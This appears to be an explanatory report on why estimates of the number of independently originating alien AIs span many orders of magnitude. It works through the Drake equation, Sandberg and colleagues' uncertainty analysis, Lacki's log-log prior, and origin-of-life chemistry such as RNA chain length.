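# How many independently originating alien AIs exist, and why estimates differ by many orders of magnitude

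## What is being counted, and over what volume

An alien artificial intelligence (AI) would be a machine intelligence whose makers descend from an origin of life separate from Earth's. Nobody has observed one. Estimates of how many exist rest on astronomy, biology and probability theory, and they range from none in the observable universe to very many, with an infinite total if space is infinite. Much of the disagreement comes from ignorance, above all about how often life begins. Some arises because researchers count different things over different regions, then compare the results as if they had answered the same question.

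The number matters in practice because of acausal trade, a proposed form of cooperation between agents that cannot interact, in which each acts on its reasoning about what the other will do. AIs far beyond the reach of any telescope could therefore be relevant to decisions here, and how relevant they are depends partly on how many there are.

### Independent origin

Two AIs have independent origins if each traces back, through its builders and their ancestors, to a separate origin of life from non-living matter (abiogenesis). All AIs that trace back to the same origin of life count as one. The count is therefore one if a species builds an AI that sends a million copies of itself to a million stars, if it builds a dozen rival AIs with opposed goals, or if its colonies lose touch and each invent AI afresh. AIs built by two intelligent species that evolved on one planet from a common ancestor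 also count as one.

Panspermia is the hypothesis that life also spreads by itself between planets or stars, for instance inside rocks that an impact throws into space. If microbes from one world seeded a hundred others, and ten of those later produced AIs, all ten AIs would share an origin. If the same microbes had also seeded Earth, the ten AIs would share that origin with us, so none of them would count.

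The reason for counting this way is statistical. Estimates multiply a number of places by the chance of success at each one. Using them to calculate the chance that nobody is out there requires assuming that the places succeed or fail independently, and colonies do not. If AIs always occurred in groups of ten, an average of one AI per region would leave about nine regions in ten with none. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, considered two natural causes of such clumping, panspermia and gamma-ray bursts (flashes of radiation that could sterilise many planets together), and found that both had only a modest effect on their results.

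Counting origins can understate the number of separate agents, since a dozen rival AIs from one species might act as a dozen separate parties to a trade. The number of origins is therefore a lower bound on the number of agents, and how far the true number exceeds it is a separate question.

### What different estimates count

The number of civilisations depends on the period being counted. Most studies estimate how many exist now, because researchers hope to hear from them. Frank and Sullivan (2015), in *A New Empirical Constraint on the Prevalence of Technological Species*, asked instead how many technological species have ever arisen. The two counts can differ greatly. If one new civilisation appears in the galaxy every thousand years and each lasts ten thousand years, ten exist at any moment, but ten million arise over ten billion years.

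A count of all the civilisations that ever exist also needs an end date. Frank and Sullivan stop at the present. *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, a Center on Long-Term Risk study of civilisations that spread between galaxies, also counts those still to come. In one of its scenarios, nearly all of them appear between 10 and 18 billion years after the Big Bang. The universe is now 13.8 billion years old.

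Astronomers who search for radio signals have good reason to leave out civilisations that send none. A count for the purposes of acausal trade should include silent AIs, because they can reason about distant agents as well as ones that send signals can. Estimates from signal searches therefore need adjusting upwards, by an unknown factor, before they can be used here.

Published figures for civilisations also need one more factor to become figures for AIs. Most of this literature takes a technological civilisation to be a species (or its successors) at least as technically advanced as present-day humanity. Some civilisations may never build an AI, and others may have died out and left one running. *The Case for Technosignatures* (2022), which discusses the observable traces of technology that astronomers look for, notes that technology may originate in biology and afterwards exist without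 it, even on a world with no biosphere.

### The volumes and their sizes

The choice of region can move an estimate further than any of these. Four regions recur.

Our galaxy, the Milky Way, contains about 300 billion stars. Searches for signals rarely extend beyond it, and many estimates cover only this galaxy.

The observable universe is the region from which light has had time to reach us. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, gives its radius as 46.4 billion light years and puts about 400 billion galaxies inside it. Science News' *Cosmic census of galaxies updated to 2 trillion* reported a much larger figure, but for galaxies that live "or have lived", which is the now-or-ever ambiguity again. Galaxies merge, and a survey sees distant ones as they were when there were more of them. NASA has since reported that its New Horizons probe measured only about half the light the two-trillion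 estimate implied. Frank and Sullivan use a total of 2 × 10²² stars.

The affectable universe is the region that something leaving Earth now, at up to the speed of light, could ever reach. It is much smaller than the observable universe because the expansion of space is accelerating, which puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach. Ord estimates that it has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Its volume is about 4.5% of the observable universe's.

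The whole universe, meaning all of space, has at least about eight times the volume of the observable universe, according to a lower bound cited in *Exceeding Expectations* (2018).

| Region | Galaxies | Stars | Planets in habitable zones | Technological species, if 1 such planet in 10¹⁵ produces one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milky Way | 1 | 3 × 10¹¹ | 6 × 10¹⁰ | 0.00006 |
| Affectable universe | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 10²¹ to 10²³ | about 2 × 10²⁰ | about 200,000 |
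| Observable universe | 4 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10²² | 4 × 10²¹ | 4 million |
| Whole universe | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown, possibly infinite |

The planet figures for the galaxy and the observable universe come from Frank and Sullivan, and the figure for the affectable universe is theirs scaled by volume. A habitable zone is the range of distances from a star at which a planet could have liquid water. The star counts come from different authors and don't match perfectly, since 4.5% of 2 × 10²² is about 10²¹, the bottom of Ord's range. Even an error of a factor of a hundred here is small compared with the step from the galaxy to the observable universe, which multiplies the count by about 67 billion. On the invented odds in the last column, two people could agree about every fact of biology and still disagree about whether we are almost certainly alone or there are millions of others,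 because they are counting over different volumes.

An AI could exist today within the observable universe and still be invisible from Earth, because telescopes show matter near the edge of that region as it was shortly after the Big Bang, before galaxies had formed. Ord doubts that whether we are alone in the observable universe is the most useful question, since more distant aliens could still meet our descendants. To rule out any meeting, humanity would have to be alone out to 79.4 billion light years. All these distances assume the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, but Ord says this is not settled science. None of the boundaries limits acausal trade, which needs no contact.

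If space is infinite, the number of civilisations is infinite too, as *Is Many Likelier than Few?* observes, but their density is still finite. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore gives averages per volume the size of the observable universe, which are meaningful whether or not space is infinite.

### The count as a product, and the Drake equation

For AIs of independent origin the count is a product of four terms:

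alien AI origins = (suitable planets) × (fraction with life) × (fraction of those with a technological species) × (fraction of those yielding AI)

Suppose, using invented values, that there are 10²¹ suitable planets, life begins on one in a million of them, a technological species evolves on one in a billion of the planets with life, and half of those species build AI. The expected number of independent AI origins is then 500,000. If life instead begins on one suitable planet in 10¹⁵, the expected number is 0.0005.

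Sandberg and colleagues found estimates of the number of habitable planets per planetary system ranging from below 10⁻¹² to above 1, and they attribute much of the disagreement to different definitions of a suitable planet. Some authors build many conditions for life into the definition, while others include few and count the rest in the fraction of habitable planets that develop life. Either method works as long as each condition is counted once. Sandberg and colleagues require little more than a rocky planet in a habitable zone, which reduces the uncertainty in this term to about a factor of a hundred. The number of suitable planets also depends on which types of star are included. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites 10¹⁹ rocky planets around roughly Sun-like stars in the observable universe and fifty times as many around red dwarfs, the small dim stars whose planets may or may not suit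 life.

The four-term product is a relative of the Drake equation, the best-known formula in the field. The astronomer Frank Drake convened a meeting at Green Bank in 1961 on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, and according to *The Grass of the Universe* (2024) the story goes that he jotted the equation down to organise the agenda. It estimates the number N of civilisations in the galaxy that we could detect at the present time:

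N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

R is the number of stars that form each year. The next two factors are the fraction of stars with planets and the average number of habitable planets per star with planets. f_l is the fraction of those habitable planets on which life appears, f_i is the fraction of planets with life that develop intelligence, and f_c is the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable. L is the average number of years a civilisation stays detectable.

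The factors before L give a rate, the number of new detectable civilisations per year. Multiplying that rate by L, the average time a civilisation stays detectable, gives the number present at any one time. In the same way, if ten customers enter a shop each hour and each stays half an hour, the shop has five customers in it on average. L is used only for this conversion, so a count of all the civilisations that have ever arisen does not need it, and Frank and Sullivan leave it out. They replace the rate of star formation with the total number of stars, then multiply the resulting number of planets by the chance that a planet ever produces a technological species. The product for AIs follows their version and adds the last fraction.

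Leaving out L removes a lot of uncertainty, since Sandberg and colleagues let it range from 100 years to 10 billion. (They stop there because the galaxy is too young for longer lifetimes to raise the number that exist now.) It also discards information, because an AI that ran for a week adds as much to the total as one that runs for a trillion years.

### Ranges, averages and luck

Sandberg and colleagues allow L to range over eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The usual way to represent this much uncertainty is a log-uniform distribution, which gives each order of magnitude in the range the same probability.

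Suppose we know only that the fraction of planets with life lies between one in a million and one. A log-uniform distribution gives each of the six orders of magnitude in that range a probability of one sixth, so the fraction is as likely to lie between one in a million and one in 100,000 as between one in ten and one. A uniform distribution over the same range would put 90% of the probability on fractions above one in ten, which is a strong claim that we have no evidence for. The log-uniform median is one in a thousand, but the mean is about 7% because large values dominate the average.

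Estimates of this kind also produce an expected number, the average over many imagined reruns of the universe, and the actual number can differ from it. Let N be the expected number of alien origins among M planets, each with the same small chance N/M. The probability that no planet produces one is (1 − N/M)ᴹ, which is very close to e⁻ᴺ when M is large. If the expected number is 1, there is a 37% chance of no origins, a 37% chance of exactly one, and a 26% chance of two or more. The chance of none is under 1% if the expected number is 5, and 90% if it is 0.1.

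Frank and Sullivan miss this distinction when they conclude that humanity is not the only technological species ever to have evolved in the observable universe so long as the chance per habitable-zone planet exceeds about 10⁻²⁴. At a chance of 10⁻²³, ten times their threshold, the expected number of other species is 0.04, and the probability that there are none is 96%. At their threshold, it is nearly certain that humanity is the only one. The existence of at least one other becomes more likely than not only when the chance per planet passes about 1.7 × 10⁻²², some 170 times their threshold.

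Estimates also depend on whether humanity is counted. Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, include it, and for an expected total of 1 they put the probability of other civilisations at 42%. The calculation above gives 63% for at least one alien origin. Earth's share of the expected total is far too small to explain the gap. The figures differ because Baak and Snoek take it as given that at least one civilisation exists somewhere and calculate the chance that there is a second, whereas the 63% is the chance of at least one among all the planets other than ours. Which approach correctly accounts for our existence is disputed.

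This sort of luck quickly matters less as the expected count grows. If the expected number of origins is a million, the actual number will almost always fall within three or four thousand of it. When one estimate gives a million and another gives one in a million, the difference comes almost entirely from not knowing the fractions rather than from chance.

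## How multiplying uncertain factors spreads the estimate

Most people who use the Drake equation multiply together a single best guess for each factor. The result is one number that doesn't show how uncertain the guesses were. Sandberg and colleagues argue that this practice is largely responsible for the Fermi paradox, the apparent conflict between the huge number of places where civilisations could arise and the absence of any sign of them.

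### Nine uncertain factors

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a toy example in which nine factors multiply to give the chance that a given star has a civilisation, in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. Suppose the best guess for every factor is 0.1. The chance per star is then one in a billion, and the expected number of civilisations is 100. The probability that the galaxy has none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so an empty galaxy would be very hard to explain.

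Suppose instead that we know only that each factor lies between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. Each factor still averages 0.1, and the expected number of civilisations is still 100. But when Sandberg and colleagues repeatedly drew the nine factors at random, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time.

This happens because errors in a product multiply. If all nine factors are really 0.15, the expected number of civilisations is about 3,800, and if they are all 0.05, it is 0.2. The average stays at 100 because a minority of draws give hundreds or thousands of civilisations, but half of all draws give fewer than about nine. No single factor in the example is very uncertain, and some factors in the real equation are far more uncertain.

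### Filling in the Drake equation

Sandberg and colleagues estimated N, the expected number of detectable civilisations now in the Milky Way, in two ways. One used other people's guesses, taken from dozens of published calculations. These give values of N from 0.0003 to 100 million, and 64% of them are above 100. The team split the calculations into their factors, then built new estimates by picking a published value for each factor at random. This reduces the effect of individual authors' biases, since someone who is optimistic about one factor may well be optimistic about all of them.

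The recombined estimates of N have a median of 100 and a mean of 53 million, with a tail of low values more than 30 orders of magnitude long. N is below 1 in 30% of them (confidence interval 27% to 52%) and below 10⁻¹⁰ in 10% of them (0.2% to 20%). The team takes a value below 10⁻¹⁰ to mean that we are alone in the observable universe. The 10% figure is so uncertain because the tail comes from a small number of very low published values. Resampling measures only how far researchers disagree, so it can't show whether they are all wrong in the same direction.

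The other estimate used the team's own judgement of what science can support:

| Factor | Assumed distribution | Variance of its logarithm (base 10) |
|---|---|---|
| R, stars formed per year | log-uniform, 1 to 100 | 0.33 |
| f_p, fraction of stars with planets | log-uniform, 0.1 to 1 | 0.08 |
| n_e, habitable planets per star with planets | log-uniform, 0.1 to 1 | 0.08 |
| f_l, fraction of those with life | from a log-normal rate (see below) | 852 |
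| f_i, fraction of those with intelligence | log-uniform, 0.001 to 1 | 0.75 |
| f_c, fraction of those detectable | log-uniform, 0.01 to 1 | 0.33 |
| L, years detectable | log-uniform, 100 to 10 billion | 5.33 |

The life factor, f_l, is the chance that life begins at least once on a habitable planet. It equals 1 − e⁻ˣ, where x is the average number of times that life would begin there while conditions allow. This is very close to 1 when x is large and very close to x when x is small. Sandberg and colleagues give x a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a median of 1 and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. About 95% of the probability then falls within a span of 200 orders of magnitude, a width they defend on chemical grounds.

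With these inputs, N has a mean of 27 million and a median of 0.32. The probability that N is below 1 is 52%, and the probability that it is below 10⁻¹⁰ is almost 38%. These figures do not yet account for the fact that we see no aliens.

The cut-off of 10⁻¹⁰ slightly overstates the probability that we are alone, because at N = 10⁻¹⁰ the observable universe, with its far larger number of stars, would still be expected to contain six or seven civilisations. The tail is so long, however, that moving the cut-off by a factor of ten changes the probability by less than one percentage point.

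### How much each factor contributes

The variances in the table are this report's own calculation from the published ranges. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and when the factors are independent, the variances of those logarithms add. If a factor is log-uniform over w orders of magnitude, its base-10 logarithm has a variance of w²/12. L covers eight orders of magnitude, so its variance is 64/12, or 5.33. The variances for the six factors other than f_l add up to 6.9.

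For f_l, the logarithm is close to 0 whenever x is above 1, which happens half the time. In the other half it follows the lower side of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50. The mean is therefore −50/√(2π), or about −20, and the mean square is 50²/2 = 1,250. The variance is the mean square minus the square of the mean:

1,250 − 398 = 852

f_l accounts for 852 of the total variance of 859 in log₁₀ N, or 99.2%. The standard deviation is about 29.3 orders of magnitude. Knowing f_l exactly would reduce it to 2.6, whereas knowing the other six factors exactly would reduce it only to 29.2.

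Counting AI origins doesn't require L or f_c, and removing both makes f_l even more dominant. With the remaining distributions and 2 × 10²² stars, there is a 35% chance that the expected number of technological species ever to arise in the observable universe is below one. There is nearly a 50% chance that life begins on practically every habitable planet, in which case the number of species is between 2 × 10¹⁷ and 2 × 10²². Most of the probability is therefore at these two extremes.

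### Why the mean and the median disagree

In *SSC Journal Club*, Scott Alexander imagines that God flips a coin and makes 10 billion alien civilisations if it lands heads and none if tails. The average is 5 billion, but finding none shouldn't surprise anyone, because there is a 50% chance of it.

The mean of 27 million in the Drake calculation arises in much the same way. The mean of a product of independent factors equals the product of their means. The means of the six factors other than f_l multiply to about 55 million. The mean of f_l is 0.5, because life is close to certain half the time and close to impossible for most of the rest, so the result is about 27 million. Lowering the probabilities in the pessimistic half would barely change this result, because a one in 10²⁰ chance of life and a one in 10²⁰⁰ chance both add practically nothing to an average.

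Within the optimistic half, the longest lifetimes account for most of the mean. The lifetime L has a one in eight chance of exceeding a billion years, and those lifetimes contribute nine tenths of its average. Lumina, a software company that rebuilt the model in its own modelling program, found only a 1.9% chance that the galaxy has more than 100 million detectable civilisations.

N is as likely to be above the median of 0.32 as below it. The median is more useful than the mean for judging whether anyone else is in the galaxy, but it doesn't measure how far above 0.32 N could be. Two distributions with the same median could have means that differ by a factor of a billion.

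The mean is the right summary if every civilisation matters equally, because the expected value then depends only on the mean, which already accounts for a large chance that there are none. But if the first civilisation matters much more than the millionth, the mean exaggerates the stakes, and we need the whole distribution.

### How sturdy the result is

Two attempts to reproduce these figures came close but did not match them. Lumina obtained a 48% chance that N is below 1, with a mean of 27.8 million and a median of 1.8. Lumina could not find the cause of the difference, even by examining the original code. Baak and Snoek also obtained 48%, but they put the chance that we are alone in the observable universe at 26%, compared with the original 38%.

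The likely cause is a unit. Lumina reports that the middle half of its distribution for x runs from 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ to 4 × 10¹⁴, which implies a standard deviation of 21.7 orders of magnitude. That is 50 in natural-logarithm units, where each unit is a factor of e (about 2.7) rather than ten. Working the probabilities out directly for various standard deviations, with the median of x held at 1, gives:

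| Standard deviation of x, in orders of magnitude | N below 1 | N below 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31% | 1% |
| 10 | 41% | 10% |
| 21.7 | 48% | 27% |
| 50 | 52% | 39% |
| 100 | 54% | 45% |

A standard deviation of 21.7 reproduces both rebuilt versions to within about a percentage point, and one of 50 does the same for the original. The two readings also give the published medians of 1.8 and 0.32. Baak and Snoek called the original's tail remarkably flat, as it would be if its standard deviation were more than twice theirs.

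The result for the galaxy therefore depends much less on the assumed standard deviation than the result for the observable universe does. Cutting the standard deviation from 50 to 10 lowers the chance that N is below 1 from 52% to 41%, and the chance that we are alone in the observable universe from 39% to 10%. There is no measurement that supports choosing 50 over 10.

The result also depends on where the bell curve is centered. Sandberg and colleagues put the median at one origin of life per planet because that makes their case harder to prove, and they report that raising it by ten orders of magnitude has little effect. By the direct calculation, the chance of being alone in the observable universe would be 32% with that higher median. Lowering the median by 50 orders of magnitude instead would raise the chance to 77%. With the median at 1, widening the curve could never push the chance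 above 50%, because half of the probability would always fall on rates high enough to make life likely on a given planet.

That limit partly answers an objection to the method. A fraction cannot exceed 1 but can be arbitrarily small, so widening its range mostly adds low values. Discovering a new chemical route to life should make life look more likely, but a careless modeller might treat the discovery as another source of uncertainty, widen the range, and conclude that life is rarer. This is a good reason to distrust a loosely chosen width, but it doesn't show that low values are impossible, and someone who finds an empty universe astonishing needs a reason to rule them out.

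The result then depends on how small f_l could be. Sandberg and colleagues set all the other factors to the most optimistic values in the literature and still found a 41% chance that N is below 1 and a 32% chance that it is below 10⁻¹⁰. But if life begins on every habitable planet, N is 10⁻⁵ even with the other six factors at the bottom of their assumed ranges. That is 100,000 times too large for us to be alone in the observable universe. If f_l were log-uniform between 0.001 and 1, like f_i, the chance that N is below 1 would be 26%, and the chance that it is below 10⁻¹⁰ would be zero.

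Lumina tried milder assumptions and found a 17% chance that N is below 1 with f_l fixed at 16%, and a 23% chance with f_l spread around an average of 9%. The company considers the original range implausibly wide. It points out that under the original distribution for f_l, life begins either almost always or almost never, with only about 2% of the probability on values between 1% and 99%. A variant in which x is itself a product of three log-uniform quantities gives a still higher chance, 84%, that N is below 1.

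A reader of Lumina's article objected more bluntly that optimists and pessimists have long disagreed about these factors, and that giving each camp a 50% chance of being right yields a 50% chance that we are alone without settling anything. This describes the arithmetic fairly, but the Fermi paradox arises only if the optimists are almost certainly right, so a real 50% chance that they are wrong is enough to remove it. The remaining dispute is whether pessimism about f_l deserves anything like that much weight, which is a question for chemistry.

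Correlations between factors change the spread less. Sandberg and colleagues treat the factors as independent, but planets where life is more likely to start might also be more likely to produce intelligence. Because f_l varies so much more than the other six factors, even a perfect correlation between it and their combined effect would only move the standard deviation of log₁₀ N from 29.3 to 31.8 if the correlation were positive, or to 26.6 if it were negative.

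That reassurance depends on the narrow range for f_i. The team keeps to the three orders of magnitude found in the literature, although it argues that later evolutionary transitions could also be deeply uncertain. If f_i were as uncertain as f_l, the chance of being alone in the observable universe would be about 62% with the two factors independent and 44% with them always rising and falling together. The second figure is lower because a planet would have one way to fail instead of two.

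### Priors that use less biology

An estimate can also start with almost no biology. In his 2014 book *Our Mathematical Universe*, the physicist Max Tegmark proposed a log-uniform prior for the distance between neighbouring civilisations, which treats every order of magnitude as equally likely before considering the evidence. The edge of our galaxy lies at about 10²¹ metres and the edge of the observable universe at about 10²⁷. If nobody else is in the galaxy, a neighbour close enough to see must lie within the six orders of magnitude between those edges, while the possible distances beyond span unlimited orders of magnitude. Tegmark concluded that we are probably alone in the observable universe.

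Lacki (2016), in *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, restates the argument in terms of p, the probability that a planet produces intelligence. The observable universe has roughly 10²¹ rocky planets, so other intelligences probably exist if p is above 10⁻²¹. With a log-uniform prior on p, the chance that p is above this threshold is 21 divided by the number of orders of magnitude the prior covers. That chance is 21% if p could be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and 2% if p could be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tegmark gives no lower limit, so his prior doesn't give a definite probability.

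Physics sets a lower limit, because the observable universe has only finitely many possible states, about e raised to the power 3 × 10¹²². But a log-uniform prior that reaches down that far gives a chance of around 10⁻¹²¹ that anyone else exists. Lacki objects that no evidence could then change the mind of someone who held this prior. An astronomer who detected an alien civilisation would have to conclude that the instrument had failed or that the detection was a hallucination, because either would be far more probable.

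Lacki's alternative starts with the number of conditions that intelligence requires. If each condition has a 50% chance of holding, the probability p that all of them hold is about one in a thousand for ten conditions and about 10⁻³⁰ for 100. Optimists and pessimists disagree about whether there are a handful of conditions or thousands, so Lacki gives equal probability to each order of magnitude in the number of conditions. That number is proportional to the logarithm of p, so the prior is uniform in the logarithm of a logarithm, which is why it is called "log log".

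With M planets and a smallest allowed probability p_min, the chance that others exist is approximately

ln(1 + ln M) / ln(1 + |ln p_min|)

(The paper describes this ratio as the chance that we are isolated, but its derivation and results show that it must be the chance that we are not.) Lacki takes M to be 4.9 × 10²⁰. For his main estimate, he bases p_min on the number of possible genome sequences, which makes |ln p_min| about 4 × 10⁹. The numerator is then 3.9 and the denominator 22.1, so the chance that others exist in the observable universe is 18%.

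Changing p_min affects this figure far less than it affects the corresponding figure under a log-uniform prior. In the comparison below, the log-log values are Lacki's, and the log-uniform values are ln M divided by |ln p_min|.

| Basis for the smallest allowed probability | Size of \|ln p_min\| | Chance of others, log-uniform | Chance of others, log-log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible shapes of a protein | 1.5 × 10⁵ | 0.03% | 33% |
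| Possible genomes | 4 × 10⁹ | about 1 in 80 million | 18% |
| Possible states of the observable universe | 2.9 × 10¹²² | about 10⁻¹²¹ | 1.4% |

The top of Lacki's range rises to 47% if intelligence has many more chances to arise than one per planet. His main figure is 18%, compared with roughly 62% from the distributions of Sandberg and colleagues and 90% from their resampling of the literature. The figures differ because the log-normal model puts half its probability on planets where life is likely to begin, while the log-log prior spreads its probability over lists of conditions that run into the billions.

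Lacki's prior is easier to defend for someone who knows nothing about how life and intelligence arise, because its answer holds even under enormous changes to its lower limit. It is less suitable for someone who knows something. For example, a chemist who showed that life needs about 100 unlikely conditions rather than a billion would rule out most of the range that makes the prior's answer so low.

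## How often life begins

Nobody has watched life begin, in nature or in a laboratory, so chemists don't yet know how many unlikely conditions it requires. Uncertainty about the fraction of habitable planets with life therefore accounts for about 99% of the spread in the estimate by Sandberg and colleagues.

### The rate model

Sandberg and colleagues treat the origin of life like radioactive decay, as a random event with a constant chance of happening. Let λ be the average number of origins per year in each litre of suitable chemistry, V the number of litres on a planet, and t the number of years the chemistry lasts. The average number of origins on the planet, written x in the previous section, is then λVt, and the formula given there becomes

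fraction with life = 1 − exp(−λVt)

Life surely began through a long chain of reactions, perhaps with several possible routes. Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, nevertheless defend modeling its origin as a single event. They treat the process as a black box that produces life with a certain probability under certain conditions, because nobody knows enough to justify a more elaborate model.

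The time t is the least uncertain of the three quantities, with a range of three orders of magnitude. It could be as short as 10 million years, if life can begin only during some rare geological upheaval, or as long as 10 billion years, if life can begin whenever a planet is habitable.

V is much harder to estimate. The right reactions might happen throughout an ocean or only in a thin film on warm rock, and they might need certain molecules at concentrations far above the average. Either restriction could shrink V by ten orders of magnitude or more, so Sandberg and colleagues allow for a range of at least 20 orders of magnitude.

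Even so, uncertainty in V and t alone would leave only about a 1% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. This assumes that V and t have log-uniform ranges of 20 and three orders of magnitude, that λ is known, and that the average planet has one origin, as in the original model. The original model gave a 38% chance, and nearly all of the difference comes from uncertainty in λ.

As a generous upper limit on λ, the team uses the rate at which bacteria divide, per unit of bacterial volume. The lower end is based on an analogy with proteins, which are chains that must fold into a particular shape before they work. A moderately sized protein that tried shapes at random would need more than 10²⁰⁰ times the present age of the universe to find the right one. Real proteins fold quickly because evolution has favoured chains whose internal forces steer them towards the right shape. Evolution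 could not help before life existed, so if the first living system had to assemble itself by random trial, λ could be extraordinarily small.

### Why length matters so much

Suppose life needs a chain of a certain length, each link can be any of four types, and only one sequence works. A chain of 10 links has about a million possible sequences, and a chain of 20 has about a trillion. Each extra link divides the chance that a random chain works by four. If the required length could be anywhere from 40 to 100 links, a range of only a factor of 2.5, the estimated chance could vary by 36 orders of magnitude.

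*Emergence of life in an inflationary universe* (Totani, 2019) estimates how often life begins with RNA, a chain molecule built from four kinds of unit called nucleotides. RNA can store genetic information and speed up chemical reactions, and many biologists think it did both before DNA and proteins existed. Totani assumes that life starts once an RNA molecule forms that can copy RNA, and that this molecule forms by the simplest route, with loose nucleotides attaching to a growing chain one at a time.

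The loose units run out after an average chain has gained about one of them. A few chains gain more by luck, but the share that reach a length of l units falls roughly as 1/l!, where l! is the product of all the whole numbers up to l. The chance that such a chain also has the right sequence is 1/4ˡ. Against these odds Totani sets the number of attempts: 10²⁵ loose units per planet in each yearly cycle, for 500 million years, with one habitable planet for every ten stars. That comes to 5 × 10³² per star, so the number of stars needed for one expected origin of life is

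stars needed = l! × 4ˡ / (5 × 10³²)

| Minimum length of RNA | Stars needed for one origin | Expected origins among the 10²² stars of the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | about 1 | about 10²² |
| 27 | 4 × 10¹¹ | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
| 30 | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 16,000 |
| 32 | 10²² | 1 |
| 40 | 2 × 10³⁹ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 50 | 8 × 10⁶¹ | 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| 100 | 3 × 10¹⁸⁵ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶⁴ |

Going from 30 units to 40 multiplies the number of stars needed by about 10²¹·⁵, and going from 40 to 50 multiplies it by about 10²²·⁶. In a universe where life would otherwise begin thousands of separate times, requiring ten more units makes even one origin extremely unlikely.

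The minimum length of a self-copying RNA chain is unknown. Chains shorter than about 25 units show no particular function, and Totani says there is reasonable hope of finding a self-copying one above 40 to 60 units. The RNA-copying molecules that researchers have made are longer than 100 units. Experiments that start from loose units have conclusively produced chains of only about ten. Some groups reported chains of 40 or 50, but nobody has reproduced those results.

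Totani's other inputs are also uncertain, by more than ten orders of magnitude in total. But for a 40-unit chain, they would have to be wrong by 17 orders of magnitude before we could expect even one origin of life in the observable universe. If 10,000 of the roughly 10²⁴ possible 40-unit chains could copy RNA, the number of stars needed would fall only by a factor of 10,000, to about 10³⁵.

Totani still considers random assembly possible, because the universe beyond what we can see may contain 10¹⁰⁰ stars or more, enough to produce a 66-unit chain somewhere. Koonin (2007) went further in *The cosmological model of eternal inflation*, proposing that in an infinite universe chance alone could assemble the machinery for copying genes and building proteins, with no earlier era of RNA-based life. Both proposals would explain why we exist, but would leave us without neighbours in any region we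 could observe.

### The case for guided assembly

Chemists who expect life to be common reject the assumption that everything has to come together at once. If every unit is random on each attempt, producing one particular 40-unit sequence takes about 10²⁴ attempts on average. If correct units stayed in place and only the others changed at random, it would take about 15. Evolution can accumulate successes like this once something is copying itself, and the dispute is over how much can accumulate before copying begins.

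A modest change in the chemistry would greatly alter Totani's result. In one variant, a fifth of the chains on a clay surface survive from one cycle to the next and keep growing, for five cycles. The number of stars needed for a 42-unit chain then drops by more than 21 orders of magnitude, from about 5 × 10⁴³ to 10²², so life could be expected to begin somewhere in the observable universe.

Short chains might also join end to end, which would be faster than adding single units. This needs a high concentration of short chains, though, and random growth makes chains rarer as they get longer. One group reported making chains of more than 120 units this way, but others have questioned whether the result is reproducible and whether the instruments were detecting clumps of short chains instead.

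*The unreasonable likelihood of being* (Endres, 2025) lists several broader ideas about how matter might organise itself. One is the autocatalytic set, a group of molecules that speed up one another's formation so that the whole group multiplies. Another is that a steady flow of energy can create and maintain local order, as it is known to do in simpler systems. Endres finds no satisfying account of how either would turn disordered chemistry into a protocell, the simple precursor of a living cell.

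Endres also tries to measure the problem in bits of information. Describing a protocell might take a billion bits, though this estimate comes mostly from the size of a computer model of a whole bacterium and is probably too high. Assembling the protocell in 500 million years would mean gaining two bits a year. The chemical soup within reach of a protocell might hold 10 million bits in molecules that each last about a day, so it would produce about 100 bits a second, or three billion a year. On these figures, less than one bit in a billion would need to persist. Nobody knows whether prebiotic chemistry could retain even that much, and if nothing persisted, the soup would start over every day. Endres regards the barriers as formidable.

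Random assembly is best treated as a pessimistic case, since any additional route to life would raise the rate. But it can't be dismissed, because no one has demonstrated a better route under realistic conditions. The distribution for λ is so wide because it has to cover both random assembly alone and the possibility of a better route.

### Carter's selection effect

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that the fact that life began on Earth is very weak evidence that life starts easily, because anyone who asks how often life begins must live on a planet where it did. Observers would all find that life began on their own planet, whether it begins on every habitable planet or on only one in 10²⁰.

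Baak and Snoek put the argument in terms of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Observers are certain to find life on their own planet whether life is easy or hard to start, so finding it leaves the probabilities unchanged. (Daniel Whitmire disputes this, and his objection belongs with the wider question of what our existence is evidence for.)

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, find one small exception. If there are N suitable places and each has a chance p of producing observers, the chance that observers exist anywhere is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With 4 × 10²¹ places, this is 98% if p is 10⁻²¹ and 0.4% if p is 10⁻²⁴. Our existence therefore counts against values of p far below 1/N. But N counts places in the whole universe. If space is infinite, observers are certain to exist somewhere however small p is, and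 our existence no longer counts against small values of p.

Carter's effect also limits the Copernican principle, the assumption that our situation is typical. Kipping and Lewis (2024), in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, note that someone who had seen only Earth might wrongly conclude that most planets have liquid water on their surfaces. Earth is a biased sample in this respect, because we could hardly have evolved on a planet without surface water. The same person might correctly conclude that planets like Neptune are common. Neptune has had little influence on whether we exist, so its presence in our solar system is closer to a fair sample.

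Kipping and Lewis argue that, before looking at any evidence, we should expect life to arise on nearly all Earth-like planets or on hardly any. They base this on a thought experiment by the physicist Edwin Jaynes, who imagined adding an unknown compound to a row of beakers of water. We would expect the compound to dissolve in nearly all of them or in hardly any, because it would dissolve in about half only if it happened to be so close to its solubility limit that tiny differences in temperature decided the outcome.

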